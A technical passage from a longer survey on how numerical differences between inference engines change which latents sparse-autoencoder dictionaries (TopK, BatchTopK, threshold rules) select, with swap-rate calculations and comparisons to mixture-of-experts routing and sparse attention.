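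The product ρσ doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. Multiplying the activations and the encoder biases by 10 spreads out the scores, which cuts ρ to a tenth, and increases σ tenfold. The margin does depend on the scale, so a margin of 0.01 is hard to interpret without knowing it.

Independence is the weakest of the assumptions, because nearly parallel rows have similar errors. If the errors of all latents near the cutoff have correlation c, the shared part moves the cutoff along with the scores, and σ√(1 − c) replaces σ. For c = 0.9, the 5.6 percent falls to 1.8 percent and the 4 latents to 1.3. The calculation also doesn't predict which latents swap. If δ is similar on every token, the same latents may repeatedly drop out of the top k, even where the overall rate is low.

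### Ties

In a coarse number format, the scores at ranks k and k+1 can be exactly equal. *Lost in the BF16 Cast* (Sahai, Raj and Srivastava, 2026) gives the spacing of bf16 numbers near a value t as 2^(⌊log₂ t⌋ − 7), where the brackets mean rounding down. Between 2 and 4 the spacing is 1/64, or about 0.0156, so scores of 2.006 and 2.001 both round to 2.0. Rounding two scores after they are computed can't reverse their order, but it can make them equal, and then the top-k kernel's tie-breaking rule determines which latent is active.

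Such ties would be common under the assumptions of the rate calculation. With ρ = 100 and a cutoff between 2 and 4, an average of about 1.6 latents share each bf16 value, and the kth and (k+1)th scores are equal on about 49 percent of tokens. If the program keeps the scores in fp32, the rate falls to about one token in 80,000. Li computed in double precision and found no tie at the cutoff in 673,701 cases.

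According to its documentation, PyTorch's *torch.topk* does not guarantee which of several tied elements it returns, and the indices may vary between calls. Its "sorted" option only orders the k elements returned. So a dictionary that ranks bf16 scores with this function could select different latents on two runs over identical scores, even on the same engine. Some other machine-learning frameworks specify how ties are broken. MindSpore, for example, documents a preference for the smaller index.

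NVIDIA's *Top-K* page covers the top-k functions in CUB, a library of building blocks for GPU programs, and gives an example with the values 10, 8, 8, 8, 6 and 5. When a program requests the top three without a guarantee of determinism, one run returns the 10 with the first and second 8, and another returns the 10 with the first and third. NVIDIA plans to break ties in favor of the smaller index by default. For now, CUB offers only the fast version without guarantees, and programmers have to request it explicitly.

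A fixed tie-breaking rule ensures that identical scores select the same latents, but it can't make two implementations agree when their scores differ. For example, suppose the reference rounds two latents' scores to 2.0 and the tie-breaking rule selects the first. If the target computes 2.009 for the second latent, which rounds to 2.0156, the second latent has the higher score and is selected instead.

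Sahai and colleagues measured how often bf16 values land exactly on a boundary in the export of ternary language models, which store each weight as −1, 0 or 1 depending on whether the original weight exceeds a threshold. In two released BitCPM models, 0.8 and 1.7 percent of the stored values differed from what fp32 arithmetic would give. In about 95 percent of these cases, the bf16 result was exactly on the threshold, and the rounding rule sent it to zero. The percentages don't carry over to a dictionary, because they are for weights rather than scores, but they show that bf16 can produce millions of ties that are all resolved in the same direction.

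### When the kth score is negative

If the scores at ranks k and k+1 are both negative, the two latents can swap without affecting the code, because the ReLU zeroes whichever one TopK selects. The effective cutoff on such a token is zero. A latent whose score crosses zero enters or leaves the code gradually, with its activation changing from 0 to 0.01, for example, and it doesn't swap with another active latent.

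Li's definition of a latent's margin takes this into account. For a selected latent with a positive score, the margin is the distance down to the (k+1)th score or to zero, whichever is higher. For every other latent, it is the distance up to the kth score or to zero, whichever is higher. A comparison of two implementations should likewise look at the nonzero entries of the code, because a top-k function can return different indices even when the codes are the same.

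How often this matters depends on the dictionary. Gao and colleagues reported that the k largest scores are almost always positive, but *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kth score is frequently negative when k is large. The inputs may explain part of the disagreement, since many of the 2026 paper's tests use an average over all the tokens of a text, which is not the kind of vector the dictionary learned to encode.

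### Margins in trained dictionaries

Two studies provide enough data to estimate ρ in the rate formulas. Li measured five pairs of public TopK dictionaries for the small language models Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents and k of 16 or 32. The median distance from the cutoff to the nearest rejected latent was 0.008 to 0.018. If the scores are scattered at random, this corresponds to a ρ between about 40 and 90. The cutoffs were 6 to 15 percent of the largest score on the same token.

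Huang and colleagues measured how the margin depends on dictionary size and k. They trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8, using 10 million tokens, with three dictionaries for each combination of three widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents) and three values of k. They call an example near-cutoff if its margin is below 0.01. The last two columns below are calculated from their shares of near-cutoff examples, again assuming random scattering.

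| k | Near-cutoff share | Implied ρ | Chance of a swap at σ = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 10% | 11 | 0.6% |
| 64 | 27% | 31 | 1.8% |
| 128 | 54% | 78 | 4.4% |

Width made almost no difference. Increasing k probably has an effect because it moves the cutoff down to where the scores are more crowded. It's less clear why quadrupling the number of latents doesn't make scores more crowded near the cutoff, but Huang and colleagues found the same in Gemma-2-9B. With k fixed at 64, the near-cutoff share was 18.5 percent for 16,384 latents and 18.6 percent for 65,536.

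Their data can also be used to test the assumption of random scattering, which predicts the near-cutoff share from the average margin. For dictionaries with k = 128 trained on 200,000 tokens, the average margin of 0.009 predicts a share of 67 percent, and Huang and colleagues measured 66.5 percent. At 1 million tokens, the prediction is 60 percent and the measured share is 61.8 percent. The prediction is less accurate at 10 million tokens, where it is 34 percent and the measured share is 54 percent. The average margin at 10 million tokens has a standard error of more than a third of its value, so a few very wide margins may have inflated it.

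The 0.01 criterion is on each encoder's own scale, so these shares aren't comparable across models or layers. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B's share of 74.4 percent at k = 128 could reflect more crowding than in GPT-2 or just smaller scores. In GPT-2 dictionaries trained on 1 million tokens, the share fell from 69.2 percent at layer 2 to 43.8 percent at layer 10, but if the residual stream grows with depth, a fixed 0.01 covers a smaller part of the score range in later layers.

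### Which latents drop out

To test whether small margins predict which latents change under a disturbance, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase short texts, and people checked that the meaning was the same. For each text and each paraphrase, the researchers averaged the layer-8 activations over all tokens and encoded the average. They then recorded which latents selected on the original were inactive on the paraphrase.

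One of their examples is the sentence "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language." For this sentence, one selected latent had rank 128, the last place available, and was 0.022 above the cutoff. For the paraphrase, which calls BIGBANG a musical group that surpasses language barriers, the same latent fell to rank 155.

The table groups the latents by their margin on the original text, with about 4,720 cases in each row. The ranks are averages.

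| Margin on the original | Dropped on the paraphrase | Rank on the original | Rank on the paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–0.156 | 94.1% | 120 | 156 |
| 0.156–0.337 | 89.6% | 104 | 133 |
| 0.337–0.561 | 83.0% | 88 | 120 |
| 0.561–0.875 | 67.7% | 72 | 99 |
| 0.875–1.31 | 44.7% | 56 | 80 |
| 1.31–2.1 | 20.3% | 41 | 57 |
| 2.1–4.47 | 8.0% | 26 | 38 |
| 4.47–62.3 | 0.6% | 10 | 13 |

In the first row, an eighth of the selected latents, or 16 per text, are within 0.156 of the cutoff. This gives another estimate of ρ, about 100 latents per unit of score.

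The trend is what the swap condition predicts, but the drop rates are too high for it to be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues model the change in a latent's margin as Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, so that a latent with margin m drops out with probability

Φ((−m − μ)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the disturbance has no preferred direction, μ is zero and no latent drops out more than half the time, however small its margin. A rate of 94.1 percent therefore requires that the margins of selected latents shrink on average when the text changes. That is plausible for paraphrase, because some latents were selected for wording that the paraphrase removed. Rounding errors have no such reason to work against the selected latents.

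ReLU probably also explains why some of the latents dropped out. Huang and colleagues count a latent as inactive if it leaves the top k or if its score isn't positive. In the third row, 83 percent of latents dropped out although their average rank on the paraphrase was 120, still inside the top 128. This is hard to explain unless many of them stayed in the top 128 but had a negative score. The rows also add up to almost exactly 128 latents per pair of texts, so they seem to include latents that were selected on the original text with a negative score and were therefore never active.

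Their other measure of how well the margin predicts which latents drop out is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen latent that dropped out had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen one that stayed. Guessing gives 0.5. At layer 8 the AUROC was 0.728, from a single trained dictionary, and at six other layers it ranged from 0.747 to 0.850. The rows of the table would give about 0.90, so the layer 8 figure must come from a different selection of cases, perhaps only latents that were active on the original. If so, 0.728 is the better guide for active latents, and the margin is useful for ranking them by risk but far from decisive.

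Huang and colleagues focused mainly on rare latents, those active on 0.5 to 5 percent of activations. The share of these that stayed active under paraphrase fell from 64.5 percent at k = 32 to 49.7 percent at k = 128, which they attribute to crowding at the cutoff. Crowding is a reasonable explanation for the effect of k, but it doesn't explain two other results. When they trained the widest dictionaries on 10 million tokens instead of 200,000, the near-cutoff share fell from 66.5 to 54.0 percent, but the share of rare latents that stayed active under paraphrase also fell, from 79.3 to 58.5 percent. A modified training objective, described in a later section, kept more rare latents active without reducing the near-cutoff share.

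Paraphrase also disturbs the activations far more than a change of kernel should. About half of the selected latents in the table dropped out. These drop rates can't be used as estimates for another engine, and the averaging over tokens makes them doubtful even for paraphrase on single tokens. Their ordering is more likely to carry over, because it follows from the swap condition whenever the errors of different latents are similar in size.

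Li's experiments test both sides of that condition on single tokens. Li set one latent at an earlier layer to zero, or scaled it down, and recorded which latents entered the active set of the next layer's dictionary. Setting the latent to zero changed the selection in 74 to 89 percent of cases, and reducing it by a tenth changed it in 19 to 25 percent. Li then tried to predict which latents would enter, given how many did. On a pair of Pythia-70M dictionaries, choosing the unselected latents closest to the cutoff identified 43 percent of them. Choosing those with the largest predicted rise in score identified only 2.6 percent, since most of these started too far below the cutoff. Adding the predicted change to each score and ranking again identified 85 percent.

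## Rank rules and threshold rules under the same disturbance

Numerical differences can push a latent across the cutoff under either TopK or a fixed threshold, turning it on or off, but the two rules are vulnerable to different kinds of error. In the six-latent dictionary used earlier, the reference scores are 4.20, 0.35, 2.75, 1.52, −0.60 and 1.50. On the reference implementation, TopK (k = 3) and a threshold of 1.51 both select latents 1, 3 and 4. The table shows what each rule selects after each of five disturbances.

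| Change in the scores | TopK | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent 6 rises by 0.03 | 1, 3, 6 | 1, 3, 4, 6 |
| Latent 2 rises by 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| All six fall by 0.02 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| All six are 1.02 times as large | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4, 6 |
| Latent 4 falls by 0.02, latent 6 rises by 0.03 | 1, 3, 6 | 1, 3, 6 |

In the first two rows, TopK drops latent 4 even though its score is unchanged, while the threshold keeps it. When all the scores move together, only the threshold makes a mistake. In the last row, both rules make the same mistake.

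### What TopK ignores

Suppose every score a_i becomes αa_i + s on the target implementation, with the same positive α and the same s for all latents. The order of the scores doesn't change, so TopK selects the same latents. But their values change, and the ReLU after the selection still cuts at zero. For example, if the kth score is −0.02, adding 0.05 to all scores turns that latent on.

An exactly equal shift is unlikely in practice. It requires a difference δ in the activation for which w_i · δ is the same for every latent, and a dictionary with many more latents than coordinates generally has no such δ. But only the latents near the cutoff matter for a small disturbance, and those with similar encoder rows shift by nearly the same amount.

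Rescaling the activation is not the same as rescaling the scores, because the biases stay as they were, as in the earlier example of a skipped division by C. Let β_i = b_enc,i − w_i · b, which is the score of latent i when the activation is zero. If the target produces αx instead of x, the new score is

w_i · (αx − b) + b_enc,i = αa_i + (1 − α)β_i

The second term differs from latent to latent unless all the β_i are equal. When activations grow, a latent's score grows by a smaller percentage if more of it comes from β_i. In the six-latent example, suppose that β is 0.4 for latent 4 and −0.8 for latent 6. Making the activation 2 percent larger gives latent 4 a score of 1.542 and latent 6 a score of 1.546, so they swap ranks. Multiplying the scores by 1.02 would have left latent 4 ahead.

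Gao and colleagues' dictionaries avoid this problem by scaling each activation to length 1 before encoding it, which removes α. Dictionaries that divide by a constant estimated on the reference implementation still have it, because the constant stays the same when the target's activations are larger.

### L0 as an alarm

A TopK dictionary selects exactly k latents on every token, so when one latent drops out, another replaces it. L0 therefore can't be used to detect a fault in the transfer. Even with activations from the wrong layer, L0 would still be k, minus any selected latents with negative scores, which the ReLU sets to zero.

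Under a threshold rule, whether a latent is active depends only on its own score. If all scores rise by s and there are ρ latents per unit of score near the threshold, about ρs more latents become active. With ρ = 100 and s = 0.05, that is five more latents per token. For a dictionary with an L0 of 32, this is a 16 percent increase, which is easy to see in an average over a few thousand tokens if both implementations process the same text.

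L0 changes much less when errors differ between latents. If the errors are independent, the earlier formula ρσ/√(2π) gives the expected number of latents that fall below the threshold, and about as many rise above it. For ρ = 100 and σ = 0.1, about four latents cross in each direction on every token. Slightly more rise above the threshold than fall below it, because scores are usually more crowded below it than above it. If the density falls steadily from 110 latents per unit of score at 0.1 below the threshold to 90 at 0.1 above it, for example, L0 rises by about half a latent. A stable L0 is therefore good evidence against a large common shift, but an eighth of the active latents could still change on every token with almost no change in L0.

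L0 also changes for reasons unrelated to numerics. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries on sequences of 1,024 tokens and then applied them to 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. With the same language model, L0 rose from 50 to 55, about as much as in the calculation above. The average reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12 percent higher than on the training data. Someone comparing L0 on long documents in one engine with a published L0 from short ones could easily mistake this increase for an effect of the engine.

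### The BatchTopK threshold

Bussmann and colleagues set the inference threshold θ by averaging the smallest value that the batch rule keeps in each batch, using the reference implementation. This gives one threshold for the whole dictionary, in the units of that implementation's scores.

If the target's scores are αa + s, a latent is active when

a > (θ − s)/α

The transfer has the same effect as changing the threshold in the reference implementation. If θ = 2 and the scores are 2 percent larger, the effective threshold falls to 1.96, and at ρ = 100 about four more latents are active per token. If the scores are 2 percent smaller, about four fewer are active. TopK would select the same latents in both cases.

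*BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations* describes a dictionary for BrainLM, a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity. According to the model card, the dictionary's file stores the threshold θ along with the mean that the user must subtract from the activations and the scale by which the user must divide them. θ is meaningful only when used with that mean and scale.

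Keeping the training-time batch rule at inference would cancel a shift or rescaling common to all scores in the batch, as TopK does, because the rule finds its cutoff from the target's own scores. But it would also make a token's active latents depend on neighbouring tokens again. Suppose that k = 2 and each batch has two tokens, so the rule keeps the four largest scores. A token has scores of 3.0, 1.4 and 0.9. Next to a token with scores of 2.5, 1.2 and 0.8, it keeps 3.0 and 1.4. Next to a token with scores of 5.0, 4.0 and 3.5, it keeps only 3.0, so the latent with a score of 1.4 turns off even though the token's activation is bit-for-bit identical.

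In a serving engine, the other tokens in a batch could come from other people's requests, so repeating a prompt could give different features. One unusual token can move the cutoff a long way in a small batch, but it hardly matters in a batch of 4,096 varied tokens. With only one token in the batch, the rule is the same as TopK.

SAELens removes BatchTopK's dependence on the batch when it saves a dictionary. Its guide, Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, says that BatchTopK dictionaries "save as JumpReLU SAEs", so users don't need to supply a batch and the result is the same at any batch size. The same applies to Matryoshka BatchTopK, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing width. A file labelled JumpReLU may therefore contain either one global threshold estimated after training or a separate learned threshold for each latent. The guide labels plain TopK a legacy architecture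 and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU instead, but mentions no such conversion for it.

### Converting a TopK dictionary to a threshold

He and colleagues used plain TopK with k = 50 to train 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, covering four sites in each of the 32 layers, with either 32,000 or 128,000 latents. They then converted the dictionaries to use a threshold θ at which 50 latents are active on average over the training distribution, instead of exactly 50 on each token. They don't explain how they found θ. One way would be to collect the scores from T reference tokens and take the (50 × T)th largest, which amounts to BatchTopK with one very large batch.

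A single threshold makes sense for these dictionaries because a latent's score is the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction, so θ is a minimum length for a contribution. During training, He and colleagues ranked latents by the score multiplied by the length of the latent's decoder direction. Afterwards they built that length into the score by rescaling each decoder direction to length 1 and multiplying the latent's encoder row and bias by the old length.

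The claimed benefit of thresholding is that it decouples the latents. But the conversion changes the active set even on the reference implementation, because the TopK cutoff varies from token to token and θ doesn't. If the kth score on a token is 1.60 and θ is 1.50, every latent with a score between them becomes active, which is about ten latents at ρ = 100. So if a comparison across implementations takes its reference features from TopK and its target features from the converted dictionary, some of the difference is due to the change of rule.

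He and colleagues also applied 64 of the converted residual-stream dictionaries, trained on the base Llama-3.1-8B, to activations from the instruction-tuned version on 4,000 chat histories. L0 rose significantly only for the two dictionaries at the last layer. Replacing activations with one middle-layer dictionary's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.090 on the instruction-tuned model, compared with 0.162 on the base model.

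The constant L0 is encouraging because instruction tuning changes the weights and L0 was free to move. With plain TopK, which fixes L0, it would have been no evidence. But the test didn't compare the two models' active sets on the same tokens, so it can't rule out that many latents became active while a similar number became inactive. The smaller loss increase also isn't evidence that the dictionaries fit the tuned model better. He et al. think loss on the chat data is less sensitive to the dictionary's errors.

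### Do threshold rules transfer better?

One argument for thresholds is that latents don't compete, so an error in one can't remove another, and fewer latents should change when the implementation changes. Another is that a mismatch between the threshold and the target will be visible in L0.

Under a threshold rule, whether a latent is active depends only on its own score. This is most useful when the target produces large errors in a few latents. If ten latents get spuriously high scores, TopK with k = 32 may drop ten latents whose own scores are fine, whereas a threshold adds the ten spurious latents and keeps the others. The reconstruction may still be bad, but a researcher watching one of the others gets the right answer for it.

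This doesn't necessarily mean that fewer latents change overall. The table compares the expected number of latents lost per token at ρ = 100, under the same assumptions as the earlier swap rates.

| Error in the scores | Lost under TopK | Lost under a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, σ = 0.001 | 0.056 | 0.040 |
| Independent, σ = 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Correlation 0.9, σ = 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.040 |
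| Correlation 0.9, σ = 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Common fall of 0.05 | 0 | 5 |

When errors are small and independent, a threshold rule loses fewer latents than TopK by a factor of √2, because a threshold crossing depends on one latent's error and a TopK swap depends on the difference between two. But latents can also enter under a threshold without replacing others, so at σ = 0.001 the active set changes for about 8 percent of tokens, compared with 5.6 percent under TopK. When errors are correlated, TopK does better because its cutoff moves with the shared part of the error, while a threshold stays fixed.

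When a latent falls below a threshold of 1.5, the reconstruction loses a contribution of length 1.5 (for a decoder direction of length 1), and nothing replaces it. Under TopK, another latent takes the lost one's place, and it makes up for much of the loss if its decoder direction is similar.

The weakest part of the case for thresholds is that θ must be right for the target. A shift or rescaling shared by all latents that leaves TopK's selection intact still moves every latent relative to a fixed θ. A user can re-estimate θ on the target's activations, but is then no longer using exactly the original dictionary. Changes in L0 are a good sign of this kind of fault, but a poor sign of errors that push as many latents above θ as below it.

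Neither rule is better in general. When two engines run the same weights, the differences should mostly be small, and the calculated losses are within a factor of about two of each other unless the errors are strongly correlated. An incorrect scale or an omitted normalization step could hurt a threshold dictionary much more, but the problem would probably show up in its L0.

### "Stability" in a different sense

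*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) scores each type of dictionary for "stability", and the results seem to settle the matter in favour of thresholds. On Gemma-2-2B activations from Wikipedia text, TopK scores 39.3 out of 100, JumpReLU scores 98.4, and the paper's own BiJumpReLU, which has a positive and a negative threshold for each latent, scores 99.8.

But this score involves no disturbance and no second implementation. It comes from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Let μ be the largest inner product, in absolute value, between any two of the dictionary's directions, after a normalization that depends on the dictionary. If

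μ < 1/(2K − 1)

then no two different combinations of at most K directions add up to the same vector. Real dictionaries rarely satisfy this for every pair of directions and every token, so Hu and colleagues use quantiles. K_q is the number of active latents that a fraction q of tokens don't exceed, and μ_q is the corresponding figure for pairs of directions. Stability is the largest q for which μ_q < 1/(2K_q − 1).

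Hu and colleagues set k to 50, so K_q for TopK is 50 at every quantile, and the score is the share of pairs whose inner product is below 1/99. With k = 20, the limit rises to 1/39, and TopK's score rises from 39.3 to 84.9 on the same model and from 49.3 to 93.4 on Gemma-2-9B.

Most of this rise is built into the formula. Hu and colleagues expect the inner products of nearly orthogonal directions to follow a Gaussian distribution. If they do, loosening the limit for the k = 50 dictionaries without retraining them would raise the scores to about 81 and 91. The comparison between TopK and JumpReLU has the same problem, since k fixes the number of active latents in TopK, while a sparsity penalty determines it in JumpReLU. The scores measure whether a dictionary's directions are easy to tell apart, which may well matter for interpretation, but they aren't evidence about which latents change between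 engines.

A theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which a threshold recovers exactly the right latents. In the simplest case, a token's activation is a sum of K directions with positive coefficients between δ_min and δ_max, and no two directions have an inner product above ε. An inactive latent then scores at most εKδ_max, and an active one scores at least δ_min − ε(K − 1)δ_max. Any threshold between these two numbers works.

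For example, suppose ε = 0.01, K = 20 and the coefficients lie between 1 and 2. Inactive latents then score at most 0.40 and active ones at least 0.62. The theorem assumes noise-free activations, but this gap means that a threshold of 0.51 tolerates any error below 0.11 in each score. TopK with k = 20 tolerates the same errors, plus any shift that is equal across all scores.

The result changes on a token with only 15 true latents. These score at least 0.72, everything else scores at most 0.30, and the threshold now tolerates errors up to 0.21. TopK has to fill five more places from the scores of 0.30 or less. Those scores come only from interference between directions and may be close together, so small errors could reorder them. The first token of a sequence may be a real example, since Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK activates very few latents there, while a TopK dictionary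 would still have to select k.

Li and Huang and colleagues found no such gap in the TopK dictionaries they measured, where scores crowded around the cutoff. Learned thresholds might be better separated from the scores. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* argues that JumpReLU should in theory be superior to BatchTopK because its thresholds can differ between latents. If a latent's scores are mostly either below 0.5 or above 2, its threshold could sit between those values, where a global θ might not fall. If training places thresholds in such gaps, ρ would be lower for JumpReLU than for TopK, and fewer latents would change under the same disturbance.

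## How often latents swap between engines running the same weights

Nobody appears to have published how often latents swap between engines running the same weights. It would be simple to measure by running the same tokens through the same weights on two engines, kernels or batch sizes, applying one TopK or BatchTopK dictionary to both sets of activations, and comparing which latents are active. The closest experiment, in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), holds the dictionary fixed but quantizes the model, so it can't isolate the effect of the engine. For now, an estimate has to combine calculation with measurements of similar selections elsewhere in language models.

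### Three ways to count swaps

For each token t, let S_t be the active set on the reference implementation and T_t the active set on the target. Let z_{t,i} be the value of latent i on the reference, and let S_t \ T_t be the latents that are active on the reference but not on the target. A comparison should report three statistics:

1. The share of tokens with any swap is the fraction of tokens for which S_t and T_t differ.
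2. The share of the active set replaced is Σ_t |S_t \ T_t| / Σ_t |S_t|.
3. The share of activation mass replaced has the same form, but adds up the values z_{t,i} of the latents instead of counting them.

Suppose a dictionary with k = 32 processes 1,000 tokens, and on 600 of them the latents at ranks 32 and 33 trade places. On every token, the active values add up to 40 and the smallest is 0.5. Then 60 percent of tokens have a swap, and the swaps replace 1.9 percent of the active set (600/32,000) and 0.75 percent of the activation mass (300/40,000).

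The mass is low because latents at the cutoff have small values. In the Pythia dictionaries that Li measured, the cutoff was 6 to 15 percent of the token's largest score. But these averages can hide a large effect on one latent. If the reference activates a latent on 400 tokens, and 300 of the 600 swaps remove it, the latent is lost on three quarters of those tokens.

Under a threshold rule, latents can enter without replacing others, so the comparison should also count T_t \ S_t.

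Both engines must process identical text. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, always taking the most probable token. In bf16, the tokens from runs with different batch sizes had diverged in 25 percent of cases by the 20th generated token. Khatri also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a property such as sentiment from an activation. At that position, a probe's classification changed in 12.9 percent of cases if the tokens had diverged and in 0.15 percent if they hadn't. If each engine generates its own text, a comparison of dictionaries could likewise mostly measure the difference in text. It's better to record the tokens from one engine and feed them to the other.

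### Changing only the batch size

At the last token of the prompt, where both runs have the same input, Khatri found that changing the batch size moved the activations by a median of 0.5 to 1.3 percent of their length in bf16, depending on the model, and by 0.13 to 0.17 percent in fp16 for Llama and Qwen (Gemma's activations overflowed in fp16). The roughly eightfold difference matches fp16's three extra mantissa bits. In fp32, almost all of Llama's and Qwen's activations were bit-identical, and Gemma's moved by about 0.00005 percent.

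For Gemma, changing the batch size in bf16 moved the activations by 0.49 percent, while switching from fp32 to bf16 moved them by 0.44 percent. So a new batch size can shift the inputs to a dictionary trained on bf16 activations as much as switching to bf16 shifts the inputs to one trained on fp32. Deeper blocks were typically only 1.6 times as noisy as one near the start.

One of Khatri's measurements is close to a TopK selection. For each text, Khatri listed the ten others with the nearest activations, out of up to 1,500, and compared the lists between runs. The overlap, meaning the shared members divided by all the distinct members of both lists, was 0.95 in bf16 and 0.99 in fp16. If J is the overlap, the share of each list replaced is

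(1 − J)/(1 + J)

which gives 2.6 percent in bf16 and 0.5 percent in fp16. In bf16, that is about one neighbour replaced for every four lists.

Decisions with wide margins were much more stable. In bf16, changing the batch size changed 0.14 percent of the probes' classifications at the last prompt token, compared with 2.1 percent of the model's next-token choices. Khatri attributes the difference to near-ties among the many possible tokens. Latents near a TopK dictionary's cutoff are like those nearly tied tokens, while latents far above it are like the probes' wide-margin decisions.

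### Expert routing in reinforcement learning

The best data on engine-to-engine disagreement come from mixture-of-experts models, which split an MLP block into many "experts". For each token, a router scores the experts and uses only the k with the highest scores. Reinforcement learning exposes routing disagreements because developers usually generate text (the "rollout") with a fast inference engine and compute the weight updates with a separate training program. *Miles v0.1* (2026) gives an example in which, with the same weights, the inference engine sends a token to experts 2 and 7 and the training program sends it to experts 2 and 8.

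In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had SGLang answer 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, then fed the same tokens through Megatron, a training framework. About 10 percent of the routers' expert selections differed between the two. Selections differed in about 6 layers for the average token, and in at least one layer for 94 percent of tokens.

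This model has 48 layers, and each router picks 8 of 128 experts. If each disagreement involves a single expert, the engines differ on 1.3 to 1.6 percent of the selected experts. The disagreement rate is therefore 94 percent counted by token, 10 percent by router decision, or about 1.5 percent by selected expert. The disagreements also cluster on some tokens, since independent disagreements at a 10 percent rate would have affected over 99 percent of tokens.

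Ma and colleagues fix the mismatch with "rollout routing replay", which records the inference engine's selection and makes the training program use it. Let I_i be 1 if the inference engine selected expert i and 0 otherwise, and let s_i be the training program's own score. Then the weight on expert i is

I_i exp(s_i) / Σ_j I_j exp(s_j)

Replay takes the expert selection from one engine and the scores from the other. Without it, the KL divergence between the engines' predictions (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) was about 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, which has no routers. Replay reduced the divergence to 0.00075, so different expert selections probably caused most of the excess over Qwen3-8B. Replay slowed training by 3.45 percent.

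*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important change for keeping reinforcement learning stable in its mixture-of-experts model, whose routers select one expert per token. The drawback of replay is the storage it needs, which *Miles v0.1* puts at one 32-bit integer per selected expert, layer and token, or about 1.5 kilobytes per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Other fixes target either the numerical differences or their effect on training. The fixes listed in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) include fp16 arithmetic and methods that cap or mask a token's contribution when the two engines assign it very different probabilities. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes arithmetic designed to give the same result regardless of how many GPUs share the work.

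Replay would also work for a dictionary. A researcher could record the k latents selected on the reference and use them on the target, with the target's scores. With k = 32, recording them takes 128 bytes per token. Small errors in the activations would then cause only small changes in the code. But the reference must already have processed the same tokens, so its own code is available. Replay would therefore be useful mainly as a diagnostic, to separate changes in the values of latents from changes in their selection.

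### Sparse attention and hidden-state fingerprints

Some recent models also use top-k selection in attention. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small "indexer" scores each earlier token s for the current token t:

I_{t,s} = Σ_j w_{t,j} ReLU(q_{t,j} · k_s)

The sum runs over the indexer's heads. The vectors q and k work like the queries and keys of ordinary attention, and the weights w depend on the current token. The main attention then uses only the highest-scoring tokens. *LongStraw* (2026) describes a version in GLM-5.2 that selects up to 2,048 tokens. Only 21 of the model's 78 layers compute a selection, and the other 57 reuse one from a nearby layer, so a single swap affects between three and four layers on average.

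There seems to be no published rate of disagreement between engines for sparse attention either. *AttentionIndex* (2026) measures recall, the fraction of the exact top k that a faster method recovers. Recall equals one minus the share of the set replaced, but the errors here come from deliberate approximation rather than differences between engines.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for customers to check that a provider ran the promised model. The provider records the k largest entries of the last hidden state, and the customer recomputes them. Like a dictionary's selection, this one doesn't affect the model's computation. Ong and colleagues compared generating text one token at a time with processing the finished text in a single pass, both in bf16. The share of mismatched positions fell as k grew, because entries near the cutoff make up a smaller part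 of a larger set. For a given k, the median mismatch was about a tenth of the maximum.

Every run also passed the check when the GPU type, the number of GPUs or the attention kernel changed. The check allows up to 38 mismatched exponents among the 128 recorded entries. A new entry in the top 128 will usually cause such a mismatch, so even the worst run probably replaced no more than about 30 percent of the entries. This is a very loose upper limit.

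### What carries over to dictionaries

The table compares these selections with Gao and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-2 small. The percentages are calculated from the published figures above.

| Selection | Candidates | k | Affects later layers | Share replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Router in Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | Yes | 1.3–1.6% |
| Nearest neighbours, bf16 | Up to 1,500 | 10 | No | 2.6% |
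| Sparse attention in GLM-5.2 | All earlier tokens | Up to 2,048 | Yes | No figure |
| Hidden-state entries in Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 128 | No | Below about 30% |
| TopK dictionary for GPT-2 small | 131,072 | 32 | No | No figure |

The swap rate depends on how large the errors are compared with the gaps between scores near the cutoff. The number of candidates is a poor guide to it. The dictionary has a thousand times as many candidates as the router, but most of them score far below the cutoff, and Huang and colleagues found that widening a dictionary barely changed how closely scores were packed near the cutoff. Under the earlier formula for small errors, a 10 percent disagreement rate means that the typical error in a router's scores is about 18 percent of the typical gap between them. The ratio for a dictionary could be quite different.

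Increasing k has opposing effects on the fraction of active latents that swap. The latents at the cutoff become a smaller part of the active set, as in *TOPLOC*, but the cutoff also moves down to where a dictionary's scores are denser.

The precision of the scoring step is easier to control for a dictionary than for a router. An engine computes router scores as it runs the model, but a researcher can compute the dictionary's scores in fp32 even if the activations come from a bf16 model. This avoids nearly all ties but does not remove errors already in the activations.

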